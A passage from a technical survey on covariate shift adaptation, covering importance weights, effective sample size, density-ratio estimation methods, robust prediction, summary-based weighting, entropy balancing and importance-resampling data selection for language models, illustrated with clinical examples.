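Maia Polo and Vicente showed in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2022) that dropping inputs can increase the effective sample size, and they recommend reducing the number of inputs before weighting. The weight based on a subset of the inputs is the average of the full weights over source records that agree on that subset. Averaging never increases the second moment, so with exact weights, dropping inputs cannot raise it. But the remaining inputs must still satisfy the covariate shift assumption, which fails if the team drops a cause of the outcome whose frequency differs between the populations.

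### Bounds based on the second moment

The second moment also appears in guarantees for weighted learning. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, considered losses between 0 and 1 and weights no larger than B. For any fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target loss ≤ weighted source loss + 2B log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E_p[w²] log(1/δ)/n).

This applies Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the error of an average using the variance and the largest possible value of its terms. The variance of w(x)ℓ is at most E_p[w²] because the loss is at most 1. In the age-band example with 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the two added terms total 0.035, compared with 0.025 for 10,000 labelled target records.

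This version does not cover normal distributions with different means, because their weights are unbounded. For unbounded weights, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri bound the error of all the models in a class at once by about √E_p[w²] × (p/n)^(3/8), ignoring constants and logarithms, where the p in p/n measures the complexity of the class. To keep this bound at a fixed level, n must grow as the 4/3 power of the second moment. The shift in ten inputs therefore multiplies the required sample by 28 under this bound, compared with 12 under the effective sample size.

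Both bounds need a finite second moment. Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, point out that this condition often fails in practice. It can fail even with a single input variable. If the source is a standard normal and the target is a normal with the same mean, the second moment is 1.15 when the target has half the source's variance, but infinite when it has twice the variance, because the source's tails are then too thin.

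### Coverage profiles

Weighting can still be practical when the weights have an infinite second moment. Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, measure overlap with a coverage profile, which gives the share of the target population whose weight is at least t, for each threshold t. The area under this curve from 0 to M is the target population's average of min(w(x), M), the weight capped at M.

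Their problem is to estimate the average of weights that the team knows only up to a constant factor. They show that an error of at most a fraction ε requires about M/ε source records, where M solves

target average of min(w(x), M) = εM.

The method divides the records into batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages. For any value of M, there are provably cases in which no method needs substantially fewer records. If the second moment E_p[w²] is finite, the target average of min(w(x), M) cannot exceed it, so about E_p[w²]/ε² records are enough, which is the usual result for importance sampling. The profile also gives an answer when the second moment is infinite.

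For the target with twice the source's variance, M is about 16 at an error of 10%. With constants set to one, the team therefore needs 160 records, compared with 100 if the populations were identical. The very large weights that make the second moment infinite belong to so few target patients that they hardly matter at this accuracy.

For the shift of 0.5 in ten inputs, the profile and the second moment give similar estimates of the number of records needed for a 10% error, about 1,030 and 1,220. For 100 inputs, the estimates are about 5 billion and 7 trillion. The second moment's estimate is then over 1,000 times too high, though even 5 billion records are more than a hospital could collect.

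A weighted loss is the same kind of average, with w(x)ℓ in place of w(x), so Block and Shetty extend the result by computing the profile for that product. Large weights in a region then do little harm if the model's losses there are small. These results assume that the team knows the weights exactly, apart from the constant factor.

### The transfer exponent

These measures describe how well a team can estimate a weighted average. A team may care more about how well any method could learn from the source data. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, studied classification under covariate shift by comparing the two populations in small neighbourhoods. Let distances run from 0 to 1. The transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which, at every typical target input x and every radius r,

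source share within r of x ≥ C r^γ × target share within r of x,

where C is a positive constant. If the density ratio has an upper limit, γ is 0. If the target has inputs of a kind that the source lacks entirely, γ is infinite. If the target lies on a surface of dimension d inside a source of dimension D, then γ = D − d, although no density ratio exists.

Kpotufe and Martinet found how many labelled target records the source records can replace. If the probability of the outcome changes at a limited rate as the inputs change, and the target is spread fairly evenly over d dimensions, n source records are equivalent to about

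n^((2+d)/(2+d+γ))

labelled target records. For a target on a surface, this matches the formula of Wang, Deb and Mukherjee in the section on density estimation with their smoothness b set to 1.

Suppose a single input x ranges from 0 to 1, the target density is uniform, and the source density is 2x, so source records are sparse near zero. The weight is 1/(2x), and its second moment is infinite. But γ is only 1, so 10,000 source records are about as useful as 1,000 labelled target records. A classifier that takes a vote among each patient's nearest neighbours achieves this rate without weights, using more distant neighbours near zero.

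The lower bound holds even for a learner that knows both input distributions exactly, so knowing the weights would not improve the rate, and a perfect model of the inputs has limited value for this kind of flexible classifier. This does not contradict Ben-David and Urner's hardness theorem, because here the outcome's probability varies smoothly and the classifier can represent it.

The exponent γ leaves out constant factors, which can be enormous. A density ratio with a maximum of 10 billion still gives an exponent of 0, but C can be as small as one ten-billionth. γ describes how fast the error falls as the source sample grows, but a hospital with a fixed number of records also needs to know C.

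Kpotufe and Martinet also adapted a procedure by Berlind and Urner for deciding which target outcomes to collect. The team collects a patient's outcome only if too few of the patient's nearest neighbours already have recorded outcomes, so it collects none if the source covers the target well. The team does not have to know γ in advance.

### The density chasm

Poor overlap also makes the weights harder to estimate. With 100 input variables that each shift by 0.5, the best possible classifier distinguishes source from target examples with 99.4% accuracy. When the populations are even further apart, a classifier can separate the two samples perfectly while learning very little about the density ratio, so classifier-based weights are unreliable across a density chasm, where the samples hardly overlap.

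If a single input x has a standard deviation of 0.1 in both populations and a mean of −1 in the source and 1 in the target, the true log ratio is 200x. A classifier that uses 20x instead still assigns practically every record to the right population, with an average cross-entropy loss of about 10⁻⁸. The correct classifier's loss is even lower, but no realistic sample would reveal the difference. Yet at x = 1, the 20x classifier implies a ratio of e²⁰ and the correct one e²⁰⁰. Without regularisation, training on such samples would keep making the classifier steeper, even beyond the correct slope.

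More records don't help much, because nearly all of them lie where both classifiers are already confident. Records between the two populations would be informative, but there are almost none.

### Bridges between the populations

One solution is to create the missing intermediate records. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, mix pairs of source and target inputs in gradually changing proportions. This produces a chain of populations p₀, p₁, …, p_m that starts at the source and ends at the target. The log ratio is then a sum over neighbouring pairs:

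log w(x) = Σ log(pₖ₊₁(x)/pₖ(x)).

In the example with means of −1 and 1, a chain of 20 steps could move the mean by 0.1 at a time. Neighbouring populations then overlap so much that the best classifier is right only 69% of the time, and its probabilities are informative about the ratio. At x = 1, the first step contributes 19.5 to the log ratio, the second 18.5 and the last 0.5, and all 20 contributions add up to the correct value of 200.

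The same example shows a weakness of the method. The first step's classifier learns from inputs near −1 and −0.9, but the team also uses it at x = 1, about 20 standard deviations away. It gives the right answer there only because the true log ratio is linear and the classifier has the same form. A flexible neural network could give almost any answer so far from its training data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Any-Step Density Ratio Estimation via Interval-Annealed Secant Alignment* that telescoping also requires training one network per step.

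Score-based methods replace the chain with a continuous path of populations p_t, where t runs from 0 at the source to 1 at the target. The log ratio becomes an integral:

log w(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂ log p_t(x)/∂t dt.

The integrand, called the time score, is the rate at which the log density at x changes along the path. In the example, if the mean moves steadily from −1 to 1, the time score at x = 1 is 400(1 − t), and its integral is again 200. DRE-∞, introduced by Choi and colleagues in 2022, trains a single network to estimate the time score for all x and t, then integrates numerically by running the network at many values of t for every input. D³RE, a later variant, adds noise to the path to make it more stable.

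Two recent methods reduce the number of network runs. ISA-DRE, from Chen, Li and colleagues, trains the network to output the average time score over any interval of t, so one run over the whole interval gives the log ratio. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-DRE, which writes the time score as a weighted sum of fixed functions of t with known integrals. The network outputs the weights in a single run.

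### How the bridges performed

Both papers use the same test. The source has d independent standard normal inputs. The target has the same means and variances, but its inputs are correlated in pairs. The methods estimate the target average of log w(x), whose true value rises from 10 at d = 40 to 40 at d = 160. (Chen, Zhao and colleagues give the correlation as 0.5, but that would make the average 2.9 at d = 40. A value of 10 requires a correlation of about 0.8.)

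| Method | Network runs per input | Squared error, true value 10 | Squared error, true value 40 | Seconds, true value 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRE-∞ | 2 | 73.91 | 1,215.69 | 0.046 |
| DRE-∞ | 10 | 0.27 | 7.08 | 0.083 |
| DRE-∞ | 200 | 0.02 | 3.31 | 0.956 |
| D³RE | 200 | 0.00 | 57.28 | 0.955 |
| ISA-DRE | 10 | 1.19 | 0.54 | – |
| OS-DRE, Gaussian functions of t | 1 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.014 |
| OS-DRE, Matérn functions of t | 1 | 0.09 | 456.11 | 0.028 |

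With Gaussian functions, OS-DRE was more accurate than DRE-∞ with 200 runs and took about a seventieth of the time. With 50 runs, the best version of ISA-DRE reduced the squared error at 40 to 0.01. These budgets cover only the use of a trained network, not training time or the number of records a method needs.

The results depend heavily on settings. At a true value of 40, OS-DRE's error was about 200 times higher with the less smooth Matérn functions than with Gaussian ones. Using 400 functions instead of 300 raised its average absolute error at a true value of 30 from 0.03 to 0.39. The table uses the ISA-DRE settings that Chen, Li and colleagues prefer, but another way of choosing values of t during training left a squared error above 600 at a true value of 40, even with 50 runs. A team with real data would have to choose such settings without knowing the true value.

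The test is also easier than weighting in one respect, because it averages log w(x) over target inputs, so positive and negative errors can cancel. Weighting uses the ratio w(x) itself at source inputs, where the test doesn't measure accuracy. A squared error of 2.30 corresponds to an error of about 1.5 in the average log ratio. If every log ratio were off by that amount, each weight would be wrong by a factor of 4.6. A common factor would cancel when the team rescales the weights, but errors that differ between patients would not.

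### Why a bridge does not increase the effective sample size

A bridge can improve the estimated ratio, but it does not change the effective sample size. The intermediate populations are mixtures of inputs with no recorded outcomes, so the team's labelled records still come from the source, and the team must still give each one its full weight w(x).

In the benchmark, the second moment of the exact weights is exp(2 × the true value), which is about 5 × 10⁸ when the true value is 10 and 6 × 10³⁴ when it is 40. A team with 10,000 labelled records therefore could not estimate the target loss by weighting, even if it knew every ratio exactly.

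A more accurate estimate of the density ratio can lower the computed effective sample size, n_eff. A classifier that understates large ratios produces fairly even weights, which inflate n_eff. Replacing it with an accurate bridge-based estimator restores the uneven weights. A larger n_eff is therefore not a good reason to prefer one estimator over another.

Bridges are more useful when the ratio itself is the goal. For example, Chen, Zhao and colleagues also use their bridges to detect images that differ from a training collection, where they need a score for each image and don't have to average outcomes.

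### Predicting where source data are missing

If the target includes patients unlike any in the source, no weighting of source records can represent them. A model can still make predictions for such patients by extrapolating, but its confidence may be unjustified. *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) proposes robust bias-aware prediction, in which the classifier becomes less certain where source data are scarce.

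Like conditional Group DRO, the method fixes the target's input distribution and takes the worst case over the distribution of y given x, but it uses a different uncertainty set. The team chooses some features f(x, y), such as each input multiplied by the outcome, and measures their averages in the source data. The set contains every distribution of y given x that reproduces those averages on source inputs. The classifier minimises the worst-case cross-entropy loss in the target over this set.

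The solution is the most uncertain distribution, averaged over target inputs, that still matches the source averages. We can find its form with Lagrange multipliers θ, one per feature. Uncertainty at x counts in proportion to the target density q(x), while the matching condition counts in proportion to the source density p(x). Setting the derivative to zero gives

q(x) log P(y|x) = p(x) θ·f(x, y) + a term that does not depend on y.

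Dividing by q(x) and making the probabilities add up to 1 gives the classifier:

P(y|x) = exp((p(x)/q(x)) θ·f(x, y)) / Σ exp((p(x)/q(x)) θ·f(x, y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes y′. This is ordinary logistic regression except for the factor p(x)/q(x), which is 1/w(x). Suppose θ·f favours the outcome by a log odds of 2 for every patient, which ordinary logistic regression would turn into a probability of 88%. With the weights from the age-band example, the predicted probability is 98% for young patients, who are relatively common in the source, and 66% for old patients. For a kind of patient that the source lacks, p(x) is zero and the prediction is 50%.

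A density ratio of 1,000 would let one record dominate a weighted average, but in robust training it only moves a prediction close to 50%. An error in a very large ratio does little harm because the model uses its inverse, and 1/1,000 and 1/2,000 have nearly the same effect. Fitting θ requires only unweighted source averages, but the team still needs to estimate the ratio to fit the model and compute its probabilities.

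### The charge of excessive caution

The method can be too cautious to be useful. Liu and Ziebart acknowledge in their 2017 paper that its predictions can be nearly uniform in regions with little source data, especially when there are many inputs. With the shift of 0.5 in each of 100 inputs, a typical target patient has a weight of e^12.5, or about 270,000. Dividing a log odds of 2 by that weight gives a probability of 50.0002%. The classifier avoids overconfidence by giving almost everyone in the target population a probability close to 50%.

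Part of the caution comes from using too few features. With only a few averages to match, the classifier can match them by making confident predictions where target patients are rare and remaining uncertain everywhere else. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) illustrates this with two inputs. Adding their squares, cubes and products as features reduced the loss in the target from 0.74 to 0.53, where uniform guessing scores 1. The paper then uses kernels to match a much larger set of features with a manageable amount of computation. More features do not remove the factor p(x)/q(x), however, so predictions still become uniform where the source has no data.

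Liu and Ziebart suggest choosing a third distribution g(x), which describes how far the team believes the patterns in the source data generalise. The factor in the classifier becomes g(x)/q(x), and the source averages receive weights of g(x)/p(x). Setting g to the source distribution p gives the original cautious method, while setting it to the target distribution q gives ordinary importance weighting. In an illustration with 100 noisy records and a source contained within a wider target, the loss fell as g widened, then rose when g reached the full target. The team can also choose a different g for each group of inputs. But it cannot tell from unlabelled data which g is right, so it has to rely on knowledge of the subject.

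Double weighting limits both the weights and the loss of confidence. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give each source record a weight β(x) and each target input a confidence factor α(x):

β(x) = min(w(x), C), α(x) = min(C/w(x), 1),

where C is a limit that the team chooses. Where w(x) is below C, records get their ordinary weights and predictions keep their full confidence. Above C, the source weight stops rising and confidence falls instead. With C = 3, a record with w(x) = 5 gets a weight of 3, and predictions for such patients get a confidence factor of 0.6. Because α(x)q(x) always equals β(x)p(x), the β-weighted source averages are unbiased estimates of the α-weighted target averages that the classifier has to match. Simply capping the weights would not keep the two sides consistent in this way.

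For ten inputs that each shift by 0.5, limiting the weights to C = 5 raises the effective sample size of 10,000 records from about 820 to about 3,000, but it makes predictions less confident for the 41% of target patients whose weights exceed 5. With 100 inputs, the same limit reduces confidence for over 98% of target patients.

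## Estimating weights from fewer dimensions

A team can compute the weights from a summary of x, such as a patient's age or a risk score, instead of estimating a density ratio over all of x. These weights are easier to estimate, but they can give the wrong answer for the target population no matter how much data the team has. This error cannot occur if the summary accounts for all of the difference between the populations, or if the model's expected loss depends on x only through the summary.

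### When a summary is enough

Write s for the summary of x. The summary weight is

v(s) = q(s)/p(s),

the target density of the summary divided by its source density. It equals the average of the full weight w(x) over source records with that summary. Let m(x) be the model's expected loss for patients with inputs x, which is the same in both populations under covariate shift. The target loss is the source average of w(x)m(x), but the team computes the source average of v(s)m(x). The difference is

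target loss − estimate = E_p[(w(x) − v(s)) m(x)] = E_p[Cov(w(x), m(x) | s)],

where E_p is a source average and Cov(· | s) is the covariance among source records that share a summary.

A covariance is zero if either quantity is constant, so the estimate is right if all records with the same summary have the same full weight. This happens when only the summary's distribution has shifted, as with age in the earlier example of two hospitals with 48 measurements. The estimate is also right if all records with the same summary have the same expected loss, no matter how much the other inputs have shifted.

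The data can reveal some violations. Unlabelled charts show whether patients with the same summary still differ between hospitals, and labelled source records show whether the loss still varies with the other inputs.

In training, the expected loss of every model the team considers must depend only on the summary s. This holds if the outcome depends on x only through s and the models use only s. If a model also uses other inputs, its loss can vary with them even if they have no effect on the outcome.

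### Weighting by age when smoking has changed

Suppose a team weights source patients by age alone, and age has the same distribution in both populations, so every weight is 1. But at every age, 20% of source patients smoke, compared with 60% of target patients. The model's expected loss is 0.4 for smokers and 0.1 for others. The weighted estimate of target loss is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16, while the true target loss is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28.

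The age weights are already exact, so more records would not reduce the error. The full weights are 3 for smokers and 0.5 for others, so among patients of the same age, those with higher weights also have higher losses. The covariance between weight and loss is 0.28 − 1 × 0.16 = 0.12, which equals the whole error. If the team adds smoking to the summary, the estimate becomes 0.2 × 3 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.28.

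Covariate shift holds here for age and smoking together but fails for age alone, because patients of the same age have different average losses in the two populations. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) point out in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that a summary is guaranteed to preserve covariate shift for every pair of populations only if it is invertible, meaning that x can be recovered from it. Using a summary that discards information therefore requires an extra assumption about the populations or the outcome.

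*Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift* (Wang and Rudin, 2017) bounds the error by the product of two quantities. One measures how much the populations differ among patients with the same summary, and the other measures how much the loss varies among those patients. If we count only variation in the expected loss, the two factors in the smoking example are 1 and 0.12, so the bound equals the actual error.

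### Bias against variance

Adding smoking to the summary removes the bias but halves the effective sample size, because the weights become uneven. Suppose each patient's loss is either 0 or 1, and the team has n source records and exact weights. The mean squared error is then 0.0144 + 0.134/n with age alone and 0.662/n with age and smoking. Age alone gives the better estimate when n is 36 or less. With 10,000 records, the typical error is still 0.12 with age alone, compared with 0.008 with age and smoking.

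Dropping an input that has shifted but doesn't affect the outcome has no such drawback. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, calculate the benefit for a summary that retains everything relevant to the outcome and a model that uses only that summary. Replacing w(x) with v(s) reduces the variance of the weighted loss by

E_p[ℓ² Var(w(x) | s)].

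They also analyse a case where one input affects the outcome and the others are irrelevant. All inputs are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the source. In the target, each has density 1 + τ(2x − 1), where τ sets the size of its shift. For the simplest predictor, a constant, each irrelevant input multiplies the excess loss from ordinary weighting by 1 + τ²/3 in large samples. Although τ = 0.5 moves an input's mean only from 0.50 to 0.58, 47 irrelevant inputs with this shift multiply the excess loss by about 43, so the team needs about 43 times as many labelled records to compensate.

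A good summary therefore keeps the inputs that affect the outcome and drops those that only identify the hospital, such as the make of its equipment, though the two kinds are hard to tell apart.

### Projections learned for the task

Wang and Rudin search for a few linear combinations of the inputs, usually one to three, that predict the outcome well without making the weights too uneven. They choose a projection matrix A to minimise

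weighted loss of the best linear model on Aᵀx + λ Σ v̂ᵢ²,

where v̂ᵢ is the estimated weight of source record i after projection and λ sets the penalty on uneven weights. Every candidate projection needs its own weights and its own prediction model, so the computer has to solve two smaller problems inside the main one. Wang and Rudin contrast this with an earlier method that looks for the directions in which the populations differ most. Such directions can capture the whole shift, but they leave a small effective sample size.

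One test of the method used simulated data with 12 inputs. The outcome was 0.2|x₁| + |x₂| plus a little noise. The first two inputs ranged from −1 to 1 in the source and from 0 to 1 in the target. The other ten did not affect the outcome, but each was positive in 10% of source records and 90% of target records. The exact weights on all 12 inputs have a second moment of about 5 billion, compared with 2 for x₂ alone. With 200 records from each population, projecting to one dimension gave an average absolute error of 0.14. Ordinary weighting and no weighting both gave 0.25.

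This summary, essentially x₂, meets neither condition exactly, because x₁ has shifted and also affects the outcome. The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the summary can still work. It does here because the weight depends on the sign of x₁, the loss depends on its size, and sign and size are unrelated in the source.

A small change to the source data removed most of the benefit. Wang and Rudin made x₂ equal to either x₁ or −x₁ in every source record, so the two inputs always had the same magnitude. In the target, they remained independent. The method now weighted the two inputs almost equally, with coefficients of about 0.49 and 0.53 instead of the earlier 0.01 and 0.99. The error rose to 0.22.

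On real data sets with artificially added shifts, using fewer dimensions reduced the loss in some cases and raised it in others. Another experiment used 27 inputs from a health survey to classify depression in Americans aged 18 to 24, who make up about a tenth of the survey's participants. With few labelled records, a one-dimensional projection did better than ordinary weighting, but its advantage shrank as the number of records approached 1,500. Training only on the young participants did far worse than any method that also used data from older ones.

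### Groups and matched averages

A team can also sort patients into groups, such as combinations of age band and smoking status, and weight each group by its share of the target divided by its share of the source. This only requires counting, but narrow groups contain few patients. If 400 target patients fall evenly into 5 groups, each count has a typical relative error of about 11%. With 40 groups, the error is about 32%. Broader groups give more precise counts but are more likely to hide a shift like the one in smoking. *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?* (2024) describes the same tradeoff for weights computed from clusters of text.

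Calibration weighting, a technique from survey sampling, matches a few averages instead. *Improving trial generalizability using observational studies* (2020) uses it to make the patients in a clinical trial resemble a wider population. The best-known version is entropy balancing, which Hainmueller introduced in 2012. Let Φ(x) be the list of quantities to match, such as age, smoking status and the square of age. The method chooses weights pᵢ for the n source records that

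minimise Σ n pᵢ log(n pᵢ), subject to pᵢ > 0, Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ pᵢ Φ(xᵢ) = the target average of Φ.

The objective measures how far the weights are from equal, so the method changes them as little as the matching allows. The solution is

pᵢ = exp(λ·Φ(xᵢ)) / Σ exp(λ·Φ(xⱼ)),

with one coefficient in λ for each matched average. In the smoking example, matching the share of smokers gives λ = log 6, so each smoker counts six times as much as a non-smoker. These are the exact weights, 3 and 0.5, up to scale. Kernel mean matching has a similar aim, but it matches a much longer list of functions approximately.

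Finding λ requires only the target population's averages, as *Transporting Experimental Results with Entropy Balancing* (2020) notes, so a hospital that cannot share patient records can still take part. *Entropy Balancing for Causal Generalization with Target Sample Summary Information* (2022) mentions a trial of the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin in which adjusting this way gave nearly the same treatment effect as adjusting with individual patients' data.

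In large samples, the weighted average outcome is right if log w(x) is linear in Φ(x), because the solution then has the same form as the true weights. It is also right if the expected outcome is linear in Φ(x), because matching the average of Φ then matches the average outcome. These are stricter versions of the two conditions above, since they also fix the shape of the relationship. When a team evaluates a model, the loss replaces the outcome, and squared error is rarely linear in the inputs. If the model and the expected outcome are both linear in 48 inputs and the noise is constant, the team may have to match the means of the 48 inputs and of their 1,176 squares and pairwise products.

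In *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026) simulated what happens when an important average is missing. Both the outcome and the density ratio depended on the product of two inputs, whose target average the team did not know. With 1,000 records from each population, the bias was −0.344 without weights and −0.113 with entropy balancing. The bias was almost the same with 500 source and 250 target records, so more data narrowed the confidence intervals without centring them better. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 84% of the smaller samples and 66% of the larger ones.

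To correct the bias, Sheng and colleagues use a richer formula for the ratio, one that includes the product, and fit it to the known averages. With the correct formula, the bias disappeared and the intervals had close to 95% coverage, although the estimates varied more. The formula can have at most one more coefficient than there are known averages.

They applied both methods to American breast cancer records. The source was 3,140 patients diagnosed in 2010 with a median household income above $75,000, and the target was 1,395 patients diagnosed in 2015 with a median household income below $40,000. Entropy balancing brought the estimated death rate closer to the target's, but a gap remained. Adding the product of tumour size and age to the formula nearly closed it. They had tested three candidate products against the known averages and rejected the other two. The result is encouraging, but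 treatment may have changed in the five years between the groups, so the missing product may not have caused the whole gap.

### Features inside a neural network

Neural networks turn their inputs into a shorter list of numbers, called features, before making a prediction. Jiao and colleagues use these features as the summary. They first train a network on labelled source records to produce features strongly related to the outcome. Then they train a classifier to distinguish source from target features, convert its output to weights, and fit a predictor to the weighted features.

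They compared this method with three variants on two simulated and four real data sets. The first method in the table predicts from the original inputs, and the other three from learned features. The numbers are percentages of correct predictions in the target, averaged over ten runs and rounded.

| Data set | No features, weights from all inputs | Features, no weights | Features, weights from all inputs | Features, weights from features |
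|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (simulated) | 95.7 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 97.0 |
| Moon (simulated) | 71.7 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 91.1 |
| Blood | 50.6 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 74.4 |
| Breast cancer | 89.1 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 92.2 |
| Haberman | 50.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Office-Caltech (images) | 37.0 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 68.9 |

Weights estimated from features raised accuracy by between 1.6 and 11.4 percentage points compared with using no weights. Weights estimated from all the inputs were less reliable, lowering accuracy on Moon and failing to raise it on two other data sets. Jiao and colleagues give no standard deviations, and some of the differences may be very small. The breast cancer scores, for example, match 57, 58, 58 and 59 correct predictions out of 64. The methods also used different networks to estimate the ratio, so the number of dimensions may not explain the whole difference.

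The ranking also depended on whether the networks were pretrained. Office-Caltech contains photographs of objects from four sources, and Jiao and colleagues trained on three sources to predict the fourth. When every network started from random values, their method beat all ten alternatives on each of the four targets. When the networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method came last on three of the four. On photographs from Amazon, for example, it scored 85.9%, against 95.8% for ordinary training without adaptation. The method's first stage may have discarded useful features the networks had already learned, but the experiments do not establish the reason.

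In theory, estimating the ratio from features instead of all the inputs can greatly reduce the error. If the log ratio has smoothness b, the part of Jiao and colleagues' error bound that comes from estimating it falls as n^(−b/(2b+d)), where n is the number of records used to estimate the ratio and d is the number of features. With b = 2, going from 48 inputs to 3 features changes the exponent from −0.04 to −0.29. But this assumes that the features retain everything relevant to the outcome. When Jiao and colleagues include the error from learning general nonlinear features, that part of the bound still depends on the original number of inputs. Learning the features uses only labelled source records, however, so the approach helps a team with large source hospitals and a small target.

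Labelled source records may not show what information the features have lost. Johansson and colleagues give an example with two inputs that always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. The outcome is 1 if the second input is positive and 0 otherwise. A model can predict perfectly in the source from either input alone. Each input has the same distribution in both populations, so weights computed from one input are all 1. Yet a model that kept only the first input is wrong about every target case. The two populations don't overlap when both inputs are considered together, so no method could tell which input to keep without further assumptions.

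### Choosing text to train language models

Developers of language models use the same idea to choose training documents that resemble a target, such as Wikipedia. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, introduced a method called DSIR. It lists every word and every pair of neighbouring words in a document, then assigns each to one of 10,000 buckets by a fixed rule called hashing. The summary is the number of entries in each bucket. If zⱼ is the count for bucket j, and aⱼ and bⱼ are that bucket's shares of all entries in the target and in the raw collection, the document's weight is

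Π (aⱼ/bⱼ)^zⱼ.

DSIR then draws documents without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. The formula treats the entries as independent, so the method only has to compute 10,000 shares for each collection instead of estimating a density over all possible counts. DSIR selected 100 million documents from the Pile, a collection of 1.6 billion text passages, in 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine.

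Xie and colleagues trained small language models on the selected text. With Wikipedia and books as the target, the models averaged 82.3% on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 80.3% for randomly chosen text. Taking the highest-weighted documents instead of sampling gave 81.4%. In a separate experiment with eight specialised tasks, models trained on DSIR's selections averaged 83.8, compared with 83.5 for text that experts had chosen and 82.6 for random text. Across eight selection methods, average performance correlated (0.82) with how closely the selected text matched the target's word counts. This suggests that the counts preserve much of the information that affects performance, though eight methods are a small sample.

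The formula multiplies one ratio per entry, so its errors grow with length. If every entry is 1% more common in the target, a document with 100 entries gets a weight of about 2.7 and one with 1,000 gets about 21,000. Xie and colleagues largely avoided this problem by cutting the text into passages of similar length. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a length bias in the original formula and tests a version that averages the log ratios instead of adding them.

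By 2026, DSIR had become a standard baseline, and newer methods mostly used summaries from language models. *Aligning the Query Space* (2026) compares DSIR's word counts with numerical representations from a neural network, and *CRAFT* (2026) groups such representations into clusters. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) still uses importance resampling, with weights from a classifier that distinguishes target conversations from others. Models trained on the selected conversations predicted target text better than models trained on the same number of random ones. For three of seven targets, they did better even with half as many conversations.

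Other methods do not estimate a ratio. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) identifies the neurons in an existing language model that respond most strongly to target examples, then ranks documents by how closely their activation patterns match those of the examples. This improved results by an average of 4.9% over random selection across six benchmarks. But selecting by rank favours the most typical documents and does not reproduce the target's mixture of topics and styles, so the average loss on the selected text does not estimate the loss on the target.

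## Training with estimated weights

Weighting the training loss changes the trained model only if the model has to trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others, as a straight line fitted to a curve does. A correctly specified model with enough data doesn't have to make this trade, and neither does a neural network that fits every training record. When weights matter, a partially corrected model often predicts better than a fully corrected one, because large weights make the result noisy. A team can also use the source data to predict the target population's missing outcomes, then use weights to correct those predictions.

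### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose a model has one input x, the average outcome at x is x², and the team fits a straight line by least squares. The input is normal with variance 1 in both populations, but its mean is 0 in the source and 1 in the target. When the mean is μ, the best line has slope 2μ and intercept 1 − μ², so it is y = 1 in the source and y = 2x in the target.

Excluding noise in the outcomes, the flat line has a mean squared error of 2 in the source and 7 in the target, while y = 2x has 7 in the source and 2 in the target. More source records only bring an unweighted fit closer to the flat line, whereas they bring a fit weighted by the density ratio, exp(x − ½), closer to y = 2x.

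If the team adds x² as a second input, the model can match the curve everywhere. The same coefficients then fit best in both populations, so weighting is unnecessary. The team can therefore check a model without target labels by comparing its weighted and unweighted fits. When the model is correct, both fits estimate the same coefficients, so a difference larger than sampling noise is a sign of misspecification.

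### Maximum likelihood with a correct model

Weighting makes a correct model's estimates noisier without reducing their bias. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that, when the model is correct, ordinary maximum likelihood on the source data is the best possible method, up to a constant factor. Shimodaira had compared it only with weighted maximum likelihood, in the limit of large samples. The new result covers every method, including those that use unlabelled target data, and holds for finite samples.

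The excess loss in the target, compared with the true model, is about

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n,

where I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and target, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. I_S⁻¹/n is roughly the variance of the estimated coefficients. I_T measures how much an error in each coefficient raises the target loss.

For linear regression on d independent standard normal inputs, if the target's means differ by a vector α, the trace is d + ‖α‖². The section on overlap described a shift of 0.5 in each of 100 inputs, which makes the weighted estimate useless. The same shift raises the trace from 100 to 125, so the team needs only 25% more records than it would without a shift. With ten such inputs, the trace is 12.5. The corresponding large-sample figure for weighted least squares is 148, so weighting requires about 12 times as many records even when the weights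 are exact.

The theorem sets no upper limit on the density ratio, but it makes other assumptions. The distribution of y given x must be the same in both populations and must belong to the model class. The source inputs must vary enough to determine every coefficient. The number of records must also exceed a threshold that grows quickly with the number of coefficients. For logistic regression with d inputs, the threshold is at least d⁴, or about 5 million for 48 inputs, although Ge and colleagues say that this figure may be much too high.

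Ge and colleagues argue that correct specification is becoming more realistic because modern models are large enough to represent almost any relation. That argument is hard to reconcile with the theorem, since such models often have more coefficients than training records. For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues confirm that weighting can be necessary, but they show it is optimal only in specially constructed cases, and their guarantee for it requires a bounded density ratio.

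### Neural networks that fit every record

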